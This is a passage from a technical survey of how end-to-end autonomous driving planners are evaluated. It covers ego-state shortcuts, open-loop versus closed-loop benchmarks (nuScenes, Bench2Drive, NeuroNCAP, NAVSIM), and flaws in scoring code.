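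They attribute the failure to limited data or a limited network. The network relies on a feature that predicts the expert's actions well, but its own actions then change how that feature behaves. They call this feedback-driven covariate shift, a form of the distribution shift that affects imitators in general. Over a drive of T decisions, an imitator with an error rate of ε can make on the order of T²ε errors in the worst case, or on the order of Tε if an expert can correct it in the situations it reaches. With 200 decisions and an error rate of 0.1%, these expressions give 40 and 0.2 errors.

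Spencer and colleagues agree that a truly hidden cause would make an imitator fail even with unlimited data. The red light is such a cause for AD-MLP, which has no cameras, so no amount of recorded driving could teach it when to start braking. VAD's cameras usually show the light. If VAD failed to respond, the likely reason would be that ego state was the easier cue in its training data, and different data might correct this.

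The disagreement over terms matters little for the nuScenes test, since the fault doesn't show up in recordings under either description, but it matters more for the remedy. De Haan and colleagues look for the inputs that cause the expert's actions, while Spencer and colleagues use a simulator to measure and correct the shift. The method of Spencer and colleagues requires recordings in which the expert at least occasionally gets into the situations the imitator will reach. A careful driver is never 5 m from a red light at 10 m/s, so ordinary recordings don't show what to do there. For such cases, they argue that a network that can't match the expert exactly needs further help from the expert.

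### Failure in simulation is not enough

Even if a planner scores well on recordings and then crashes in simulation, causal confusion may not be the reason. Guan and colleagues give four structural reasons why open-loop and closed-loop scores disagree:

- Open-loop evaluation uses situations produced by the expert, while closed-loop evaluation uses those produced by the planner.
- Open-loop errors often penalise valid alternatives to the recorded path.
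- Open-loop measures usually include no reactions from other road users and no penalties for breaking traffic rules.
- Closed-loop results also depend on the controller, the simulator's vehicle dynamics and chance.

Only the difference in situations is directly connected to ego state, and it can also harm a planner without ego-state input. The other three would cause disagreement even if a planner used its cameras perfectly.

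Other papers point to further causes. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a mismatch between training, which minimises the difference from an expert, and driving, which requires good results over many steps. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) adds that waypoints close to the recorded path can still be hard for a controller to follow. Its method of refining planned paths won the HUGSIM challenge, a closed-loop driving competition. This suggests that the shape of the path accounts for part of the gap.

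Evidence for causal confusion would be stronger if the same planner, trained with and without an ego-state input, predicted better but drove worse with the input. PDM-Open showed this pattern on nuPlan when it had ego history but no centre line. On nuScenes, researchers can measure only the predictions.

Guo and colleagues instead looked for unjustified reliance on detected objects inside SparseDrive, another trained camera-based planner. They removed the objects one at a time from its internal representation and measured how far each removal moved the plan. They then used each object's class, its position relative to the car's path and the time to a possible collision to judge whether it could physically matter.

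On nuScenes, relevant objects influenced the plan 9.5 times as much as irrelevant ones. In some frames, however, the most influential irrelevant object moved the plan as far as a relevant object did. Suppressing the irrelevant objects changed the open-loop measures by less than 0.1 m, so L2 error would hardly show whether a planner had this fault or whether it had been fixed.

The audit shows that SparseDrive usually distinguishes objects that matter from those that do not, but the audit did not compare the objects' influence with that of ego state. The geometric rule can also be wrong, because a parked van outside the car's path may be a good reason to slow down if it hides a pedestrian crossing.

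### The dispute over open-loop testing

Researchers who accept the nuScenes findings disagree about the remedy. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation*, the 2024 paper that introduced a planner called UAD, asks whether open-loop evaluation is meaningless and answers no. It blames the large share of straight driving and the choice of measures, and it values open-loop tests because their speed helps researchers develop new methods. Its main evidence is a breakdown of average L2 error by driving command:

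| Planner | Straight (m) | Left turns (m) | Right turns (m) | All samples (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.98 | 1.48 | 1.27 | 1.03 |
| VAD-Base | 1.19 | 1.47 | 1.39 | 1.22 |
| UAD without special training for turns | 0.89 | 1.55 | 1.51 | 0.97 |
| UAD | 0.84 | 1.39 | 1.16 | 0.90 |

The version of UAD without special training beats UniAD overall but does worse on both left and right turns. This weakness doesn't show in the overall average, which supports the paper's argument. The collision rates on turns are less informative because there are so few turns. UAD's 0.22% rate on left turns amounts to less than one of 301 samples.

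*DriveE2E* also argues that open-loop evaluation is useful when the driving is varied enough. On its more complex scenes, AD-MLP had both the highest L2 error and the worst closed-loop results. Harder data can therefore make the ego-state shortcut much less effective. But identifying the worst planner is easier than ranking good ones, and *DriveE2E* still describes closed-loop evaluation as essential.

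Separating samples by command would not reveal the planner's error in the braking example, because a car that brakes on a straight road has the command "go straight". A separate score for the moments when braking begins would reveal it, with an error of 13.5 m. To that extent, the UAD paper is right that better data and measures can reveal the problem. But this score would still test the planner only in situations a human driver had produced, so it could not show whether a planner that brakes half a second late then brakes harder or drives into the queue.

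Li and colleagues consider better datasets and metrics more urgent than further gains on nuScenes. They also warn that removing ego state from the planners would not make nuScenes results reliable.

Dauner and colleagues advise against using open-loop measures as the main indicator of planning performance. For researchers who still want to assess how humanlike a plan is, they suggest scoring only about the first two seconds, the part that nuPlan's controller uses. On nuScenes, however, scoring a shorter plan would make the shortcut more effective, because ego state predicts the near future best. In the braking example, a planner that misses the start of the stop is off by 13.5 m after three seconds but only 6 m after two.

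By 2026, these criticisms had become common. *LaWanle* (2026), a November paper on why leading driving models fail at simple turns, states that nuScenes error metrics reward planners for extrapolating ego state. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends treating open-loop scores as supporting evidence rather than final proof of driving quality. Guan and colleagues advise researchers to test planners on real recordings, using measures of safety and progress, and also in a closed-loop simulator with reactive traffic. They note that even success in a simulator doesn't establish that a planner would drive well on a real road.

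## From 2024: the same kinds of planner in closed-loop simulation

nuPlan's main tests give planners boxes instead of camera images, so they couldn't show how UniAD or VAD would drive. From 2024, researchers tested these designs in simulators that draw new camera images each time the car moves. AD-MLP completed almost no routes without a fault, and its errors were already large on recordings from the same simulators. UniAD and VAD also failed on more than half of their routes. These failures don't establish that ego state was the cause, because other faults lead to the same crashes. In the most widely used of the benchmarks, the controller even did some of the steering in place of the planner.

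### CARLA and Bench2Drive

At each step, the open-source CARLA simulator renders the car's camera views, moves the surrounding traffic and works out how the car responds to steering, throttle and brake. *Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses CARLA to set up 220 short routes, each built around one difficult situation. The routes cover 44 kinds of situation and test abilities such as overtaking, emergency braking and obeying traffic signs.

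A route's score starts as the percentage of the route that the car completes. Each infraction then multiplies it by a fixed factor: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting another vehicle, 0.7 for running a red light. The driving score is the average over all n routes:

driving score = (1/n) · Σ Rᵢ · pᵢ₁ · pᵢ₂ · …

Here Rᵢ is the percentage of route i completed, and each p is the factor for one infraction. A car that covers 90% of a route and runs one red light scores 90 × 0.7 = 63. Running a second red light lowers the score to 44.1. The success rate counts only routes that the car finishes in the allowed time without an infraction, so it excludes this one.

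Because the factors multiply, a long route with many infractions scores close to zero however well the car drives in between. Running ten red lights would reduce the score for a completed route to less than 3 points. Short routes avoid this, but middling scores on them are easy to misread. A car that finishes every route but hits one vehicle on each has a driving score of 60 and a success rate of zero.

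The planners that researchers test on Bench2Drive have the same designs as on nuScenes, but they learn from recordings of an expert driver in CARLA. Jia and colleagues also scored them in open loop on such recordings. They later revised their driving scores, and HyperAI's *bench2drive on bench2drive*, a table of published results, lists the newer ones:

| Planner | Average L2 error on recordings (m) | Driving score, June 2024 | Driving score, revised |
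|---|---|---|---|
| AD-MLP | 3.64 | 9.14 | 18.05 |
| UniAD | 0.73 | 37.72 | 45.81 |
| VAD | 0.91 | 39.42 | 42.35 |

AD-MLP didn't finish a single route without an infraction. UniAD had a lower L2 error than VAD, but drove slightly worse in the first set of results and slightly better in the revised set. This difference in driving is too small and unstable to show whether L2 error ranks competent planners correctly. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) examines that question across two benchmarks.

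### AD-MLP on harder recordings

AD-MLP's L2 error on Bench2Drive is five times UniAD's, whereas on nuScenes it matched the camera-based planners. An open-loop test on Bench2Drive's recordings was therefore enough to show AD-MLP's weakness before any closed-loop driving. In *iPad*, a paper on a camera-based planner, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) give the usual explanation that nuScenes is mostly straight driving. Every Bench2Drive route contains something the expert has to respond to.

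*DriveE2E* found the same pattern with real traffic. Its researchers recorded 100 hours of video at 15 intersections in Beijing, using elevated cameras that can capture road users who would be hidden from a car. They tracked the road users, selected 800 scenes and rebuilt the intersections in CARLA. Planners trained on 400 of the scenes, and the tests below used 200 others. The surrounding traffic repeats its recorded movements, as in nuPlan's non-reactive mode.

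| Planner | L2 error at 1 s (m) | L2 error at 2 s (m) | Success rate (%) | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD-MLP | 4.98 | 11.75 | 1.0 | 29.0 |
| MomAD | 0.68 | 1.28 | 29.6 | 61.0 |
| VAD | 0.62 | 1.16 | 35.0 | 62.3 |
| UniAD | 0.69 | 1.47 | 47.0 | 77.6 |

AD-MLP's average error over the two columns is 8.36 m, compared with about 1 m for the three camera-based planners. Among those three, VAD has the lowest error and UniAD the highest, but UniAD drives best by a wide margin.

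Harder scenes cannot fully explain AD-MLP's result. A car that brakes at 8 m/s², close to the limit on a dry road, travels 4 m less in one second than it would at constant speed. AD-MLP's average error after one second was almost 5 m, so a rule that held the car's true speed constant would have done better. The network must have made poor use of its speed input, perhaps because it had only 400 short scenes to learn from or because its input data was faulty. *DriveE2E* therefore overstates how much varied driving weakens the ego-state shortcut. The same may be true of the 3.64 m on Bench2Drive. Scoring a constant-speed rule on both sets of recordings would show how much of the error comes from the scenes.

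*DriveE2E* breaks down its results by situation, including stopping at a red light, where an ego-only planner should fail. AD-MLP succeeded in 4.5% of these scenes, probably one out of 22. VAD succeeded in only 23% despite having cameras, while UniAD succeeded in every scene counted. UniAD's true rate may be somewhat lower, because its percentages imply that the breakdown left out about 25 of its 200 scenes. VAD and UniAD both normally receive ego state, so access to it does not by itself stop a planner from responding to a red light.

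### NeuroNCAP

Bench2Drive and *DriveE2E* retrained the planners on simulated images. *Neuro NCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2024) instead tested UniAD and VAD with the weights their developers had trained on nuScenes. It used a neural radiance field, a network that learns the three-dimensional appearance of a recorded scene and can then draw it from positions the recording car never occupied, or with vehicles moved to new places.

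Ljungbergh and colleagues chose 14 scenes from the nuScenes validation data and placed another vehicle on a collision course with the ego vehicle. The tests follow the style of Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars. The other vehicle is either stationary in the ego vehicle's lane, approaching head-on in that lane, or crossing from the side. If the ego vehicle keeps its speed and steering, it hits the other vehicle after about four seconds. The researchers ran each scenario 100 times with small random changes.

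Avoiding the stationary vehicle is not difficult. A car travelling at 10 m/s starts the test about 40 m away from it. Ljungbergh and colleagues limit braking to 6 m/s² in the final version of the paper, and at that rate the car needs 8.3 m to stop.

Both planners received rendered images, a driving command and the ego state. The simulator calculated the ego state from the car's own simulated motion, so a planner that had not yet braked received no sign of braking. The ego state contained none of the human drivers' reactions that leak into the nuScenes ego state.

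The table shows the share of runs that ended in a collision. The "final step" is UniAD's collision-avoiding optimisation, a version of which Ljungbergh and colleagues added to VAD. They also tested a simple rule that keeps the car's speed constant until UniAD or VAD detects something less than two seconds ahead, then brakes.

| Planner | Stationary (%) | Head-on (%) | Side (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
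| UniAD without final step | 87.8 | 98.4 | 79.6 |
| UniAD with final step | 34.8 | 92.4 | 78.8 |
| VAD without final step | 96.2 | 99.6 | 81.6 |
| VAD with final step | 28.7 | 73.6 | 49.8 |
| Braking rule, UniAD's detections | 9.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Braking rule, VAD's detections | 6.0 | 100 | 100 |

The benchmark also gives up to five points per run:

score = 5 if there is no collision, otherwise 4 · max(0, 1 − impact speed / reference speed)

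The reference speed is the impact speed of a car that does nothing. Without its final step, UniAD averaged 0.84 points in the scenarios with the stationary vehicle. The 12.2% of runs without a collision account for 0.61 of those points. The remaining 0.23 came from the runs that ended in a collision and corresponds to an average impact speed only about 7% below the reference. In the head-on scenarios, the reduction was less than 1%. UniAD therefore hardly braked in the runs where it crashed.

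Poor perception does not explain this. When the stationary vehicle was between 5 and 25 m away, UniAD detected it 97 to 98% of the time and VAD 96 to 100%. The braking rule avoided more than 90% of these collisions using the same detections. The rendered images are also unlikely to be the cause. On the original drives, replacing the real images with rendered ones raised UniAD's three-second L2 error only from 1.16 to 1.24 m and left its detection score almost unchanged.

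Blanking VAD's images on nuScenes had shown that its plans depended little on them. NeuroNCAP then showed that UniAD and VAD could detect a vehicle in their path and still drive into it. Reliance on ego state could explain this, but so could the training data. nuScenes contains ordinary driving without collisions, so it gave the planners few if any examples of an emergency stop or a swerve. Ljungbergh and colleagues attribute the crashes to this difference between the training data and the test. They did not run versions of the planners without ego state, which might have separated the two explanations.

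The final step improves the NeuroNCAP score, but that score penalises only collisions with the inserted vehicle, so a car that leaves the road to avoid it can still receive full marks. On nuScenes, the same step had made UniAD's road-edge collisions more than four times as common. The step also adjusts each waypoint separately, which in some runs made the car steer into the other vehicle and accelerate just before impact.

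The inserted vehicle follows a fixed path and never reacts. The scenarios leave out moving pedestrians because the renderer cannot draw them realistically. *Gen-NCAP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later introduced a benchmark with 300 interactive scenarios of eight types.

### Why a planner fails in closed loop

The same crash into a parked van can have any of three causes. A planner affected by causal confusion treats its own steady speed as a reason not to brake. Compounding error, in which small drifts lead to ever less familiar views, can occur without causal confusion. Or the controller may be unable to carry out a sensible plan.

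Some of the behaviour on Bench2Drive resembles causal confusion. In *Comfortably Stuck* (October 2026), Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues re-ran eight planners on all 220 routes. UniAD and VAD stood still 46% and 48% of the time, compared with 7 to 32% for the other six. The inertia problem seen in earlier CARLA networks would produce this behaviour, but cars also stand still after a crash or when the planner reaches a situation it doesn't recognise.

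Better results after closed-loop training would not identify the cause either. In *MAPLE*, Yasarla, Hegde and colleagues (2026) blame compounding error for the failures of planners that learn only from recordings. They trained a planner on sequences of its own predicted actions and report a driving score more than 25% higher on Bench2Drive. But this training should also help a planner that relied too much on its own motion, because its past actions no longer reveal what an expert has decided.

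The term "causal confusion" can refer to opposite faults. *iPad* uses it for planners that respond to irrelevant parts of the scene, whereas in the nuScenes debate it meant planners that respond to too little of the scene. Removing ego state could help only with the second fault.

#### Plans that the controller cannot follow

The evidence that execution matters is more direct, because researchers can change it while leaving the planner alone. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*, a September 2026 study, smooths a planner's path before the controller receives it. The method, called ECO, fixes the car's last few actual positions and the planned endpoint. It then moves the waypoints in between to minimise a weighted sum:

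3 · (abrupt changes) + 8 · (sharp turns) + 0.05 · (distance from the original plan)

ECO receives no information about the road or other vehicles. It also keeps the planner's endpoint, so it cannot add a stop the planner left out. Any improvement must therefore come from the shape of the path. The researchers tested it in HUGSIM, a simulator that rebuilds real scenes and lets the traffic react. HUGSIM's score, from 0 to 100, combines route completion with safety and comfort.

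| Planner | Score without ECO | Score with ECO |
|---|---|---|
| VaVAM | 18.1 | 31.0 |
| UniAD | 26.8 | 32.4 |
| VAD | 15.7 | 17.4 |

VaVAM, a planner built on a video-generation network, gained the most. 44% of its waypoints had implied motion beyond the simulator's limits on acceleration, jerk or turning, compared with 16% for UniAD in the scenes taken from nuScenes. In those scenes, ECO raised UniAD's score by 9.5 points but moved its plans an average of 3 cm further from the human path, which would have made its L2 error slightly worse. VaVAM's plans were also closer to the human path in runs that ended in a collision (median distance 1.2 m) than in runs it completed (2.0 m).

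Part of VaVAM's gain in HUGSIM came from comfort, which rose from 14 to 97. But its score also rose in AlpaSim, which does not measure comfort, from 11.0 to 24.5. Replacing AlpaSim's controller had an even larger effect, raising the unmodified planner's score from 11.0 to 32.8.

With ECO, VAD gained only 1.7 points in HUGSIM, with a standard deviation of 1.0 across repeated runs. Its plans already met most of the motion limits, so their shape cannot explain most of its failures there. For VaVAM, ECO added 36 points on easy scenes but only 1 to 3 on the two hardest levels, where aggressive vehicles often require a different endpoint.

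VAD improves more when the added software also takes account of traffic. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners*, kept a trained VAD unchanged and used its predictions of other road users to choose among adjusted paths. They also added a reward for progress and a separate braking rule. On Bench2Drive, the driving score rose from 42.3 to 55.9 and average route completion from 56% to 72%, while collisions fell from 117 to 97. Much of the gain seems to come from keeping the car moving, since route completion rose by a larger proportion than collisions fell. But as in NeuroNCAP, VAD's predictions contained information that its plans had not fully used.

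Imitation appears to be particularly weak at teaching planners to choose a speed. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds modules to UniAD and VAD that score possible speeds for the risk of a collision or of illegally passing a traffic light or stop sign, then pick one of the speeds rated safe. UniAD's success rate on emergency-braking routes rose by 46.7 percentage points. On traffic-sign routes, the success rate rose from 14 to 55% for UniAD and from 19 to 68% for VAD. The cameras evidently provided enough information to stop correctly on many more routes than the original planners did. Those planners may not have learned to use this information because they relied on ego state, but another possible reason is that the imitation loss gave rare braking events little weight.

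### Steering towards the target point

Closed-loop tests can contain shortcuts too. A planner in CARLA follows a route using a driving command, a target point on the route ahead, or both. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (2023), Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger showed that planners given a target point learn to steer towards it instead of working out their lateral position from the scene. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues summarise this result and add that the shortcut partly explains some gains credited to new architectures.

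Once a planner is driving, its ego state reflects its own past mistakes, but the target point stays on the route whatever the planner does, so steering towards it brings a drifting car back. This shortcut therefore helps in a closed-loop test, at least until the car has to leave the direct line to the point, for example to pass an obstacle.

Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that Bench2Drive's default controller itself uses the same shortcut. It calculates one steering angle towards a point about 4 m along the planned path and another towards the target point. It uses the second whenever that angle is smaller or the car is far off its intended line. The designers meant this to steady the car on straight roads, but in some scenarios the controller replaced the planner's steering in more than half of all frames.

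The researchers switched this behaviour off and tested UniAD and VAD on Dev10, a standard selection of ten Bench2Drive routes. They also corrected the distance to the target point, which was typically 5 m in the training data but had been a median of 65 m for UniAD and 17 m for VAD during tests. For comparison, they tested a car that ignores all sensors, drives at a constant 5 m/s and steers towards the target point.

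| Planner and set-up | Driving score | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant speed, no sensors | 48.6 | 20 |
| UniAD, default | 53.4 | 30 |
| UniAD, own steering | 19.8 | 0 |
| UniAD, own steering and corrected target point | 26.1 | 10 |
| VAD, default | 52.4 | 30 |
| VAD, own steering | 52.5 | 30 |
| VAD, own steering and corrected target point | 59.3 | 30 |

Under the default set-up, a car without any perception came within five points of both UniAD and VAD. On these ten routes, the closed-loop test distinguished the two planners from a blind rule hardly better than nuScenes had distinguished them from AD-MLP. However, the blind car succeeds by using the route that the simulator supplies and, unlike AD-MLP, does not use its ego state. With only ten routes, a single success changes the success rate by ten points.

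UniAD's score fell by more than half when it used its own steering, while VAD's barely changed. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues noticed that UniAD handled perception and prediction well but its planner made little use of the results. They suggest that this may explain the drop. The explanation agrees with the NeuroNCAP results, but they do not report a separate experiment to confirm it.

With both corrections, UniAD scored 37.6 and VAD 46.2 across all 220 routes, reversing their order in Jia and colleagues' revised results. The steering fault affects only planners that pass waypoints to the default controller. Of the eight planners in the study, only UniAD and VAD do this. The researchers did not check how the other planners' training data was collected, so those planners may still face unfamiliar target distances.

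### A comfort measure that rewards standing still

Bench2Drive reports comfort separately from the driving score, using limits on acceleration, jerk and turning that nuPlan took from human driving. It divides each route into one-second segments and calculates the share in which the car stays within every limit. Every segment in which the car is stationary therefore counts as comfortable.

Aghajanzadeh and colleagues also found several errors in the calculation. The code calculates jerk as if CARLA recorded ten measurements per second instead of twenty, which doubles the result. It compares turning rates in degrees with limits in radians, which inflates the rates by a factor of about 57. It also treats the turning rate as turning acceleration. As a result, a segment almost always fails if the car moves during it.

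Across the eight planners, the comfort score correlated at 0.97 with the share of time spent stationary. VAD and UniAD had the highest comfort scores, at 46 and 39, and the lowest driving scores. *Multimodal Action Diffusion for Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists a planner with a comfort score of 52 that completed only 7% of its routes successfully, and also criticises the comfort score's strict definition.

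Fixing the code reduced the correlation to 0.66. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues then divided routes by distance instead of time, so that a car gains nothing by standing still, and the correlation fell to 0.06. The original measure had also suggested that planners with high driving scores drive harshly. With the new measure, this trade-off disappears among planners that drive at similar speeds, although eight planners are too few to rule out a weaker trade-off.

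### Bench2Drive scores in 2026

Newer planners score far above UniAD, VAD and the blind car. AlignDrive had the highest driving score listed by CARLA Leaderboard's *Bench2Drive* in June 2026, at 89.07. In the October re-run by Aghajanzadeh and colleagues, TFv6, which combines cameras and lidar, reached 94.47 with a success rate of 85.9%. SimLingo, a planner built on a language model, scored 87.7, and SparseDriveV2, which chooses from a fixed set of paths, scored 87.2.

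PDM-Lite, a rule-based planner that receives the exact state of the simulated world, scored 96.59 in the same tests, with a success rate of 91.2%. TFv6 is only about two points behind this planner with perfect perception. Both TFv6 and SimLingo receive a target point, so they can use the steering shortcut that Jaeger and colleagues described. But a car that only steered towards the target point would not stop for pedestrians or red lights, and TFv6 finished about six routes in seven without an infraction.

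## 2024 to 2026: NAVSIM and attempts to repair open-loop testing

Closed-loop simulation is slow and its images are artificial, so researchers also tried to repair tests that use recorded drives. NAVSIM, a widely used result of this work, leaves out scenes a car could handle by holding its speed and does not measure a planner's distance from the human driver's path. An ego-only network scored about 66 out of 100 on it, while UniAD and other planners with cameras scored about 84. In August 2026, however, a planner scored 94 with cameras and 91 without any images of the current scene, using only stored features from earlier drives at the same place.

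### Removing the easy scenes

The four researchers behind PDM-Closed built NAVSIM with eight others, including Weng, who had audited the nuScenes scoring code. *NAVSIM* (2024) takes its scenes from OpenScene, a 120-hour selection of nuPlan driving with images from eight cameras.

The team first scored a rule that keeps the car's speed and heading constant. The rule scored 79 out of 100 on the unfiltered data because so much driving consists of waiting or going straight at a steady speed. Human drivers scored 91. The team then removed every frame on which the rule scored above 80. They also removed frames on which the human scored below 80, which often had labeling errors. On the remaining frames, the rule scored 22 and the humans 95. About 103,000 of these frames are used for training and 12,000 for testing.

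NAVSIM also fixes the leak in the nuScenes driving command, by deriving the command from the lanes along the route.

### One plan, simulated once

In NAVSIM, the planner receives real sensor data from a single moment, with up to 1.5 seconds of earlier frames, and returns a path for the next four seconds. A controter then steers a simple vehicle model along this path, while all other road users repeat their recorded movements. NAVSIM simulates the plan's consequences but remains an open-loop test, because the planner gets no further input during those four seconds. It therefore doesn't need to render new images.

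Its score, PDMS, is a shortened version of nuPlan's closed-loop score:

PDMS = 100 × NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

NC (no collisions), DAC (drivable area compliance), TTC (time to collision) and C (comfort) are checks taken from nuPlan's score. As in nuPlan, causing a crash with another road user or leaving the road brings the total to 0. EP (ego progress) is the distance covered along the route as a share of what PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner, could safely have covered. The benchmark averages the score over all frames.

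In the pedestrian crossing example from the start, this score can detect the crude planner's failure to react before the driver brakes. The planner holds the car's speed and its plan hits the pedestrian, so NC is 0 and the frame scores 0. Half a second after braking begins, the recorded car is doing 7 m/s, and the planner continues the braking and stops after 12.25 m. If PDM-Closed stops after 15 m, EP is 12.25 / 15, or 0.82, and the frame scores 100 × (4.1 + 5 + 2) / 12, or 92.

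If the other six frames score about the same, the planner averages 81 on a scene in which it would have run the pedestrian over. The filter removes scenes that can be solved by holding a constant speed, so it would keep nearly all of these frames, where doing so would hit the pedestrian. It does not remove scenes that can be solved by constant braking.

Even so, the first results differed sharply from those on nuScenes:

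| Planner | Input | PDMS |
|---|---|---|
| Constant speed and heading | Ego state | 20.6 |
| Ego-only network | Ego state and command | 65.6 |
| UniAD | Cameras and ego state | 83.4 |
| LTF | Cameras and ego state | 83.8 |
| TransFuser | Cameras, lidar and ego state | 84.0 |
| Human driver | | 94.8 |

TransFuser is a fairly small planner developed in CARLA, and LTF is its version without lidar. The ego-only network scores almost 18 points below UniAD. TransFuser also depends little on ego state. Without speed and acceleration, it still scored 81.8, which is 1.5 to 2.6 points less than with them, depending on which of three training runs is the baseline. By contrast, removing ego state from VAD had more than tripled its L2 error on nuScenes.

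To check PDMS against closed-loop driving, the NAVSIM team ran 151 planners in nuPlan's simulator. PDMS correlated better with the closed-loop score than nuPlan's own open-loop score did, both overall and within each of five types of planner. Some of this agreement arises because PDMS and the closed-loop score share most of their terms. The correlation also rose when the team shortened the closed-loop drives from 15 seconds to four, the length of a NAVSIM plan. The team cautions that a high PDMS does not always mean good closed-loop driving, and recommends testing in CARLA as well.

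### Version 2: images from positions the car never reached

A four-second plan that starts from the human driver's position cannot show whether a planner recovers from a mistake. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) added a second stage to test this and released the result as NAVSIM v2.

The first stage works as before, except that other vehicles now react to the ego vehicle by following the Intelligent Driver Model. For the second stage, Cao and colleagues rebuilt each scene with Gaussian splatting, which represents objects as many small, soft blobs of colour that a computer can draw from new viewpoints. They then rendered in advance what the cameras would show four seconds later from a grid of positions around the human driver's. The grid extends 2 m to each side in steps of 0.5 m. Along the road, the positions are 5 m apart and span the range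 the car could reach by braking or accelerating at up to 4 m/s².

The planner makes a new four-second plan from each rendered position. The final score multiplies the first-stage score s₁ by a weighted average of the second-stage scores:

score = s₁ × (Σ wᵢ·s₂ᵢ) / (Σ wᵢ), with wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ² / 0.2)

Here dᵢ is the distance in metres between rendered position i and the point where the first plan ended. If that plan ended exactly on a grid position, that position gets about 63% of the weight and its neighbours half a metre to either side get about 18% each. A planner that drifts right therefore has to plan from a position on the right.

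The score for each plan, now called EPDMS, adds penalties for driving against traffic and running red lights, and terms for lane keeping and for comfort across successive plans. It ignores any violation that the human driver also committed, so it does not penalise a planner for briefly crossing the centre line to pass a parked lorry if the human did the same. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that this may also hide real faults.

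Across 83 planners, scores on the new test had a correlation of 0.89 with scores from eight-second closed-loop drives in nuPlan (R² of about 0.8), compared with 0.83 for a single-stage test (R² of about 0.7). The new test requires an average of 13 plans per scene, while the simulator requires 80. All 83 planners received exact boxes and maps instead of images, so the comparison shows that the two-stage procedure works for planning but does not test the rendered images. It also left out the traffic-light and lane-keeping terms because nuPlan's closed-loop score lacks them.

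A separate check suggests that the rendered images are good enough. When they replaced real images at the original positions, LTF's planning score fell only from 62.3 to 61.0. At the shifted positions it fell to 44.2, although LTF recognised the road and vehicles there almost as well. Most of the loss therefore came from the change in position rather than the rendering.

The official test, navhard, uses 450 difficult scenes. On its leaderboard in March 2026, a constant-speed planner scored 11.4, an ego-only network 14.1 and LTF 25.1. The best planner with cameras scored 54.5, and PDM-Closed, which has perfect perception, scored 56.6. Many papers instead report EPDMS on the easier frames of version 1 without the second stage, a practice that Cao and colleagues discourage. *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026)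 lists the same TransFuser at 83.6 on those frames and 27.6 on navhard.

Cao and colleagues present the second stage as a test for causal confusion as well as for recovery, but its design limits how much it can reveal. They give each rendered position a past motion taken from a human drive whose speed and acceleration are within 1 m/s and 1 m/s² of the recorded driver's. If the recorded driver was braking at 2 m/s², the planner's second-stage ego state will also show braking, whatever the planner did in the first stage.

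### How well the scores predict driving

Both versions of NAVSIM had an advantage in nuPlan because its closed-loop score is much like their own. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* instead compares published NAVSIM results with driving scores on Bench2Drive, the CARLA benchmark of short, difficult routes. It uses rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the planners in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite. Because a low L2 error is good, an L2 error that predicted driving well would have a correlation near −1 with the driving score.

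| Open-loop measure | Planners | Rank correlation with driving score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 error | 7 | −0.36 | 0.43 |
| PDMS | 8 | 0.90 | 0.002 |

The paper reports −0.36 for L2 error, but the ranks in its own table give −0.14. Neither value is statistically significant. The PDMS figure is correct, but both it and the L2 figure are imprecise because there are so few planners. A standard approximation gives 95% ranges of about 0.5 to 0.98 for PDMS and −0.88 to 0.54 for the published L2 figure. The data are therefore consistent with L2 error predicting driving about as well as PDMS does.

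The two rows also cover different sets of planners, and the L2 row uses an older scoring rule that penalizes slow driving. Only UniAD, Hydra-MDP and Hydra-NeXt appear in both. Their L2 errors are 0.73, 0.82 and 0.92 m, their PDMS values are 83.4, 86.5 and 88.6, and their driving scores under the older rule are 37.7, 52.8 and 65.9. PDMS ranks the three in the same order as their driving scores, and L2 error ranks them in reverse. Comparing the same planners under the same rule is fairer, although three planners could easily fall into either order by chance.

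The researchers took all their figures from earlier papers, mostly from single runs, and note that repeated Bench2Drive runs of one planner can differ by about five points. The planners also differ in their image networks, sensors and training data. Newer planners tend to do better on every benchmark, which would produce a positive correlation even if NAVSIM tested little of what matters in CARLA.

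The planner SafeDrive has the best NAVSIM results for collisions, staying on the road and time to collision. It ranks third of eight in PDMS but fifth in driving score. The paper attributes this to excessive caution, which lowers the score only slightly over four seconds but can make a car miss a green light and eventually run out of time. But Hydra-NeXt and VADv2 made less progress than SafeDrive on NAVSIM and had higher driving scores, so caution cannot be the whole explanation.

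Other studies are less favourable to open-loop testing. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) found an even weaker link between offline error and simulated driving than earlier work had. A measure based on the model's uncertainty improved the correlation by more than 13%. *BridgeSim* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested planners trained on recordings in closed-loop simulation, and the correlation with their open-loop scores fell sharply once a simulation lasted longer than the planned path. The paper attributes this mainly to training, which rewards a complete fixed path even though a car in closed loop follows only the beginning before it plans again. Differences between real and simulated images were less of a lasting problem, because adjusting the planner's image features largely corrected for them.

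The most encouraging result comes from *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), a study from the robotaxi company Waymo. Waymo trained a series of models of the same design on up to 447,000 hours of driving. The models receive road maps, traffic-light states and the tracked movements of road users, and predict how everyone will move. As Waymo used more computing power for training, the models' prediction error on recordings fell along a smooth curve.

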